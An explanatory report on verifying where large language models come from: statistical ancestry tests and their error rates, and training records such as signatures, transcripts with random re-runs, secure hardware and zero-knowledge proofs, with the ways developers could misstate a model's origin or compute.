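A model can have several ancestors, because a developer may merge two models or fine-tune one that somebody else had already fine-tuned. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, therefore produce a list of ancestors instead of a single name. They measure how far each candidate's answers are from the suspect model's and check whether the closest candidate stands out from the others. To see how much it would stand out by chance, they shuffle the measurements among the candidates a thousand times. If it stands out, they add it to the list, remove it from the pool and repeat the check on the rest. They stop when no candidate stands out. If the list is still empty, the method found no parent among the candidates.

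Researchers tested this method on 455 models with up to about 3 billion parameters. When two of 50 candidates were real ancestors, its list of suspected ancestors included both in 96 per cent of trials and averaged 2.1 names. The method took about 100,000 prompts, which cost $22 to generate.

The mathematical guarantee is only that, given enough prompts, the list will include every true ancestor at least 95 per cent of the time (or at whatever level the tester chooses). A list of all 50 candidates would always satisfy it. Short lists protect innocent developers, but the guarantee doesn't cover the length of the list, and the short lists in the experiments are a measured result on small models. The proof also defines the true ancestors as the candidates whose answers are closest to the suspect's. It therefore assumes that closeness comes from ancestry, which is the point in dispute in most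 cases.

Qiu and colleagues also propose a "non-infringement score" that developers can use to defend themselves. It averaged above 0.85 for models with no ancestor among the candidates and close to zero for models with one. A high score helps a developer accused of building on a particular model, if that model is among the candidates. It only weakly supports a claim to have trained from scratch, because a developer who started from a model that wasn't a candidate could also score well.

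### Large models after heavy training

Most of these error rates come from small models. Evidence on the large models that companies sell is thinner and less encouraging. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) tests 165 models available through APIs by repeatedly requesting one-token answers and comparing how often each model gives each answer. At the threshold where the two error rates are equal, the method failed to match 7.3 per cent of pairs of answer sets from the same model and wrongly matched 7.3 per cent of pairs from different models. These figures are for recognising the same model, which is easier than recognising its descendants.

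The results for ancestry were mixed. Cogito v2.1, a 671-billion-parameter model with a documented DeepSeek base, was closest to three DeepSeek models. But one of Nvidia's Nemotron models, a documented descendant of Llama 3.3, was closer to Qwen models than to any Llama. Heavy further training had obscured its origin, so a tester who attributed it to the nearest family would have named the wrong developer.

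The results for Palmyra X5 are harder to interpret. The company Writer sells it as its own model and has not named a base. *One Token Is Enough* puts its distance from Alibaba's Qwen3-235B at 0.141, while the typical distance between two samples from the same model is 0.140. *Forty Questions* (2026) found that the two models were each other's nearest neighbours on 96 questions with one-word answers, but adds that this does not prove that one came from the other. Writer's API also charges for 243 tokens when the user sends a one-line question, so hidden instructions may be affecting the answers. The similarity is still strong enough that a customer could reasonably ask Writer about it.

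Researchers also struggle to find reliable examples to test against. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) uses 22 models with publicly documented parents, but only 15 of those relationships had the best grade of documentation. It deliberately includes siblings and grandparents as wrong answers, since telling a parent from its close relatives is the hard part. *TokenPrint* (2026), which compares models using 250 runs of each, presents its results as hypotheses for others to investigate more closely.

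### Similar answers without shared weights

Models trained on the same web pages learn the same habits. In Nikolić and colleagues' collection of smaller models, GPT-2 large gave the same next token as GPT-2 medium on 64 per cent of prompts. It agreed just as often with Megatron-GPT2, which they also count as a separate base model. Two medical models from different companies might agree even more, because both have learned the same narrow subject.

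Distillation causes a similar problem. An API test can't tell a student model from a fine-tuned copy of its teacher, which is one reason the DeepSeek-like answers from Agentaus 1 did not settle where its weights came from. Comparing weights can distinguish the two, because a student that started from its own random weights has none of its teacher's. For the same reason, Bin Adil and Aamir say that weight tests can't detect distillation.

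| Answers | Weights | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | Match | One model came from the other, or both came from a third |
| Similar | No match | Distillation, or much the same training data |
| Different | Match | Shared ancestry, with heavy further training |
| Different | No match | No relationship, or a very thorough disguise |

A match between two models doesn't show which came first. Release dates usually do, but a company may have trained its model long before publishing it.

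### Twenty derived models in a thousand

Suppose a purchasing agency screens 1,000 models whose sellers all say they trained them from scratch, but 20 of the models started from one particular open model. The agency uses a test that detects 90 per cent of such models and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. It correctly flags 18 of the 20 and wrongly flags about 10 of the 980 whose sellers told the truth. More than a third of the 28 accusations would therefore be false.

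The same test would have almost perfect precision in a collection where most models are derived. One collection that Nikolić and colleagues used has 383 derived models and 148 with no known parent. The test would flag about 345 models correctly and one or two wrongly, a precision above 99 per cent. A published precision figure therefore doesn't carry over to a different group of models.

The paper's own test would do worse than the hypothetical one. At 90 per cent precision and 82 per cent recall, roughly its results for that collection, it would identify about 314 parents correctly and 35 wrongly. Some of the 35 would be derived models matched to the wrong parent. If half were models with no parent, the test would have wrongly flagged about 17 of the 148 such models, or nearly 12 per cent. Applied to the agency's thousand models, it would find 16 of the 20 and wrongly flag more than 100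 honest sellers.

One way the agency can improve its odds is to run a second test on the flagged models. If the second test were as accurate as the first and its errors were independent, it would flag about 16 of the 18 real cases again and almost certainly none of the 10 false ones. A second API test is a poor choice because shared training data would produce the same false matches in both. Comparing weights is better, if the seller allows it.

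The other is to test only models that are already under suspicion. A flag from the agency's test multiplies the odds that a model is derived by 90 ÷ 1, or 90. If 20 in 1,000 models are derived, a flagged model has a 64 per cent chance of being one of them. If the agency already thought the odds were even, perhaps because a base model's name had appeared in an error message, the same flag would raise the probability to about 99 per cent.

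### What a contract, a court or a treaty would need

A contract can set its own standard, so it can use a fairly weak test. A buyer might require the seller to name every base model and to let an independent examiner compare weights if an API test flags the model. An honest seller whose model was flagged would then face an inspection rather than lose the sale. The parties should agree on the test, the controls and the threshold before anyone has a result to defend.

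Civil courts in common-law countries usually decide which account is more probable. The 64 per cent from the screening example would narrowly meet that standard, but a sensible claimant would not rely on it, because the court can order the other side to produce its weights. An expert would also have to give an error rate for models like the one in dispute, and results from models with 4 billion parameters are weak evidence about one with 700 billion. Proving derivation may not win the case, because many licences allow it and the claimant would still have to show a missing notice, a broken term or a false statement.

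Very small probabilities need care in front of a judge. *Model Correlation Detection via Random Selection Probing* (2025) reports p-values as low as 10⁻³⁰⁰ for some related models. A p-value is the probability of seeing a result at least that strong by chance alone. It isn't the probability that the developer is innocent, because shared data and distillation can produce a strong result too. The paper also reports that its method occasionally flagged models that weren't closely related when the tester didn't include an unrelated model for comparison.

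A prosecutor alleging fraud would have to meet a higher standard and prove intent as well, which no test of the model can do.

Two governments that signed a treaty would have no judge to order disclosure, and neither would accept a result it could not reproduce. They would have to agree on what counts as derivation, including whether distillation does, and publish the code and models used for the comparison. If a government wanted to keep its weights secret, inspectors from both sides could run the comparison on a computer inside the owner's facility and take away only the scores. Even then, few parties would be cheating at any one time, so a flag could well be a false alarm and should lead first to a request for an explanation.

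## Records that tie a model to its training

An ancestry test infers a model's origin from the finished model. A developer can instead create evidence during training, including evidence of things the finished weights don't reveal, such as how many steps the training took. This evidence ranges from a signature on the finished file, which is the easiest to create, to a mathematical proof of every training step, which is the hardest and which nobody has yet produced for a large model.

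### Signing a model file

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short code. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same code. To sign a model, its developer hashes the files and signs the code with a secret key, much as a chip does when it proves its identity. Anyone with the matching public key can hash their own copy and check whether it matches the one the developer signed.

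In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models. It works with models of any format and size, according to *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025). Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the user also states who they expect the signer to be, so a valid signature from anyone else fails the check. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF has also added signing to Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets.

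Google (2025) says signing lets users verify that an application is using exactly the model its developers created. A signature shows only that the file hasn't changed since someone with the key signed it, not that the signer created the model. If Rakuten had signed Rakuten AI 3.0 on launch day, every download would have passed the check even though DeepSeek's copyright notice was missing. The signature would have been useful later, because Rakuten could not have denied publishing that version.

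*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes that developers also sign statements about the training, including the datasets, code, settings, type of accelerator, and start and end times. Each statement includes the hash of the model file, so nobody can attach it to a different model. The paper lists six kinds of training claim, but none specifically for the starting weights. Even with a complete list, the statements would be the developer's own account of the training.

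### Model cards and bills of materials

Model cards are written for people, while a bill of materials lists a product's components in a form that software can read. A model's bill of materials might name its base model, datasets and code. The Ecma standard that separates a component's lineage from its chain of custody defines a format for such lists.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign voluntarily, includes a documentation form where developers name any general-purpose model already on the market that they fine-tuned or modified, or write "N/A" if there is none. The AI Act also requires providers to publish a summary of their training data. In the European Commission's template for that summary, providers state whether they used synthetic data from other AI models, including through distillation, and which models they used.

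Nobody checks most of these answers, just as Hugging Face doesn't check the base model a developer enters. But a form makes it harder for a company to stay silent about starting with someone else's weights, because answering "N/A" would be false. The Code's form goes mainly to regulators and companies that build on the model, so ordinary customers may never see the answer.

A bill of materials is more useful if it includes the hash of the base model's files. Anyone can then hash the published files and confirm which version the developer means. But they still have to trust the developer's claim that training started from that version.

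### Re-running part of the training

A training transcript is a record detailed enough for someone else to repeat the training. It contains the data in the order the model saw it, the code and settings, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved along the way. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed using transcripts to prove which data produced a model. Repeating an entire run would cost the verifier as much as it cost the developer, so the verifier repeats only a few short stretches. With later refinements, the procedure works like this:

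1. The prover hashes every item of training data, then hashes all those codes together with a random number. The result is called a seed.
2. A public formula turns the seed into the model's starting weights and the order of the data.
3. The prover trains as usual and saves a checkpoint at regular intervals.
4. The prover sends the verifier hashes of the data, code and checkpoints. This commits the prover, because a file swapped in later would not match its hash.
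5. The verifier picks some segments between checkpoints at random.
6. The prover supplies the data and the first checkpoint for each chosen segment. The verifier trains from that checkpoint and compares the result with the next one.

Without the seed, a prover could claim that the finished weights were its random starting point and invent a short, harmless training run. The seed makes the starting weights and the order of the data depend on the data itself, so changing one item changes both.

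The prover also has to commit before the verifier chooses which segments to check, or it could prepare honest checkpoints for those segments alone. *OVIG* (2026) enforces this order. *SciCheck* (2026) draws the segments using a number that doesn't exist until the prover has committed, such as the hash of the next block in a blockchain. The draw happens after every pass through the data, so the prover can delete the checkpoints that weren't drawn. This saves a lot of storage, since the weights of a 405-billion-parameter model take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

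Choi and colleagues tested their methods on GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, which they trained for 18,000 steps with a checkpoint every 1,000. They also found a check that takes less computing than re-running the training. A model is unusually good at predicting text it has just trained on, and the effect fades as training goes on. If the transcript is true, the model's memory of each batch of text should peak at the first checkpoint after it trained on that batch. Testing 1 per cent of the data this way took about 1.3 per cent as much computing as the original training.

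The memory check exposed a transcript that joined two separate runs, because the later checkpoints had not memorized the earlier data. It also exposed checkpoints invented by averaging real ones, and runs that had skipped some of the declared data. It could not expose extra data, because the verifier has no copy of undeclared text. Re-running the affected segment did expose extra data, because the weights came out different. But Choi and colleagues concede that a modest amount of extra data in a few segments would go undetected.

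Their protocol also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, an increasingly important part of how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training data as it goes, so nobody can hash the data in advance.

An honest re-run of training gives a slightly different result, because of the same rounding differences that make a model's answers vary between GPUs. The verifier has to tolerate a small gap, and a cheat can hide small changes inside it. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, removed this gap by training at higher precision and recording how borderline numbers were rounded. They repeated training exactly on three types of NVIDIA GPU, for models of 23 and 117 million parameters. *Verde* (2025) instead keeps the arithmetic in a fixed order, so nobody has to store the rounding decisions.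 This made training a Llama model with about a billion parameters 1.6 times slower, compared with 1.2 to 1.4 times for the earlier method on GPT-2.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that reduces the overhead further. It takes a small fingerprint of the weights at every step and chains the fingerprints together, so a change between steps breaks the chain. It re-runs only 1 per cent of steps. On models of up to 2 billion parameters trained on two GPUs, it added at most 19 per cent to the training time and 11 per cent to the memory. It almost always detected added, removed and substituted data in the amounts Liu and Sharma considered harmful.

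That result depends on spreading the altered data evenly, as Liu and Sharma did in their tests. If the system has a 1 per cent chance of checking each step, the chance of catching a change confined to n steps is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 95 per cent for 300 steps but only 10 per cent for ten. They also assume that the developer cannot tamper with a disguised checking program running on the developer's own machines. That assumption may be good enough for researchers competing on a leaderboard, but a government with a strong motive to cheat would put far more effort into breaking the program.

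### Checking without seeing the weights

In Choi and colleagues' protocol, the prover gives the verifier its data, weights and code, and they left confidentiality for later work. No leading developer would share these with a rival's government. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests re-running segments of the training run in a data centre that both sides trust. In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, the prover keeps the records and gives the verifier only signed hashes. The verifier picks records at random, and the prover loads them into a room with no outside connection. Only an answer in a format both sides agreed beforehand leaves the room. Each side can use its own processors and compare results, so neither has to trust the other's chips.

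Another option is an enclave, a protected part of a processor whose contents the machine's operator can't read. The processor signs a measurement of the software running inside the enclave, as a GPU does with its firmware. According to *Double Blind Evals* (2026), the verifier can't interpret the measurement without rebuilding the same software and getting the same result. The guarantee also fails if the processor's secrets leak.

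A developer could do all of its training in this protected mode, though this used to make training much slower. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, found that training on four protected GPUs took 8.68 times as long on average, because the GPUs had to encrypt everything they sent one another. GPT-2-XL was still about three times slower after they tuned the settings. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, tested two models of about 40 billion parameters on a single machine with eight newer GPUs. They measured a slowdown of only 10 to 13 per cent, or 24 per cent in one low-precision setting. The slowdown is probably greater for large runs, which use thousands of machines, because the protected mode blocks the fast direct link between GPUs and the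 network.

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, avoid this by training on ordinary GPUs and using an enclave only for the checks. During fine-tuning, the provider records hashes at the edges of small blocks, each covering, for example, four layers of the model over three training steps. A customer later chooses blocks at random, and the enclave recomputes them and reports whether they match. The customer never sees the weights, and no enclave has to hold the whole model.

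A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical certificate that a calculation was correct, and it needs no special hardware. The verifier can check it without seeing the private inputs. For example, a developer could prove that one step of training was correct while keeping the weights secret. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a scheme in which the developer commits to the starting weights and the data, proves each training step, and then combines the proofs into one.

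Proofs of training are slow to produce. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step for VGG-11, an old and fairly small image classifier. At that speed, proving the 18,000 steps in Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment would take about six months. Proofs for larger models usually cover only adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers train while leaving the base model unchanged. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) calls proving adapters the natural place to start.

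Liang and colleagues therefore prove only how well a finished model predicts text. The developer commits to the model, the auditor chooses the text, and the developer then proves the model's score. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters, and checking took less than half a second for models of that kind. Because the proof doesn't cover training, a company that had merely renamed someone else's weights would pass.

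*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, proposes a way to prove the training of models with hundreds of billions of parameters. Developers would commit to their intermediate results as they trained, and prove only the small samples that auditors challenged. The three researchers estimate that this would add 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training, whereas Baker and colleagues had reported an estimate that proving all of the training would cost about 500,000 times as much as the training itself. Most of the added cost comes from making the arithmetic repeatable, which the researchers estimated from tests with a 7-billion-parameter model.

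The rest is a design that they think could become a working prototype in about three years. They say nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward half of a training step for a model with a million parameters or more. They presumably mean a proof that uses the ordinary arithmetic of GPUs, since elsewhere they cite a system that did this for tens of millions of parameters. The design also doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2.

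*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that zero-knowledge proofs usually reveal the training procedure, which may be a trade secret, because the verifier has to know which calculation the proof is about. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose keeping the detailed specification private and publishing only its hash.

### Four lies

A developer might say that it trained a model from scratch, on its own data, with a certain amount of computing, and that it trained no other models. Each part of that statement could be false.

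| Evidence | Omitted base model | Understated compute | Undisclosed distilled data | Second, undeclared run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature on the file | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Model card or bill of materials | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Transcript with random re-runs | Caught if the verifier checks the starting weights | Usually caught inside the run, missed outside it | Usually caught if left off the list, missed if mislabelled | Missed |
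| Training in secure hardware | Caught if the hardware signs the starting weights' hash | Caught inside the run, missed outside it | Caught if left off the list, missed if mislabelled | Missed |
| Zero-knowledge proof of every step | Caught if the proof covers the starting weights | Caught inside the run, missed outside it | Caught if left off the list, missed if mislabelled | Missed |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a score | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

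**The omitted base model** is the easiest to catch, but re-running random segments isn't enough. The false claim may affect only the first checkpoint, so the verifier should always check that one against the seed. A developer could also start honestly and switch to another model's weights halfway through. If the run has 100 segments, re-running five at random would find the switch only 5 per cent of the time. The verifier should also measure how far the weights moved in each segment and re-run the one with the largest jump.

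An honest developer that fine-tunes an existing model needs to start its transcript from that model's weights rather than from a seed. Jin and colleagues assume that the provider has published a trusted hash of the base model. Cursor could have done something similar by committing to the hash of the Kimi K2.5 files that Moonshot published. A transcript from that point would show where Cursor started and what it added, but not how Moonshot trained Kimi.

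**Understating compute** within a run is hard, because model size and the amount of data largely determine the number of operations. To report a lower total, a developer has to leave steps out of the record, and then the weights don't match when someone re-runs that part. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose adding a running total to each proof, so that a developer who had promised to stay below a limit could not produce a valid proof after crossing it.

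The transcript doesn't cover all the work done before the run. The European Commission's count includes private synthetic samples that the developer generated and threw away, but the transcript contains only the ones it kept.

**Undisclosed distilled data** can be left off the list of training data or listed under a false description. Suppose a developer secretly trains on 5,000 of Claude's answers, each 2,000 tokens long. At the batch size that Choi and colleagues used, these would fill about 20 training steps, and a system that re-ran 1 per cent of steps would catch them about 18 per cent of the time. The developer would be less likely to be caught if it listed the answers as its own staff's writing. Every re-run would then match and every proof would be valid, because these methods check the arithmetic, not who wrote the text.

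The teacher's developer might be able to help, because Liu and Sharma's certificate lets a verifier ask whether a particular text was in the training data. In principle, Anthropic could search for answers it had recorded, but an exact-text search would miss any that the student's developer had reworded.

**A second, undeclared run** defeats every method in the table, because records of the declared run, however detailed, contain no information about other runs. The verifier could check every step of the declared run and find no errors while the developer trained another model in the next building. Requiring a valid transcript for every model a company sells would help with public products, but the company could still use an undeclared model internally.

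To find a second run, a verifier has to work out what each chip was used for. Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s and the declared run accounts for 15 million of the 21.6 million GPU-hours available over 90 days. At the speed the Commission assumes, the remaining 6.6 million hours would be enough for about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is more than the EU threshold. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) makes the general point that knowing how a set of chips was used over time limits how large an unaudited model could be.

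The developer may reply that the chips were answering customers' questions. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* considers totals like these insufficient against covert development and calls for evidence of each piece of work. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes a way to check, without revealing a data centre's confidential work, that it is not doing frontier training. The check relies on a property that the paper argues inference naturally has and frontier training cannot have.

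*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes tapping every cable that carries information in or out of an AI cluster and hashing everything that passes. Auditors could later demand the data behind any hash, so a developer would struggle to move an undeclared model out unnoticed. Inspectors could also look for traces of such a model in the chip logs that Shavit proposed. Neither method would find a second training run on smuggled chips at an undeclared site.
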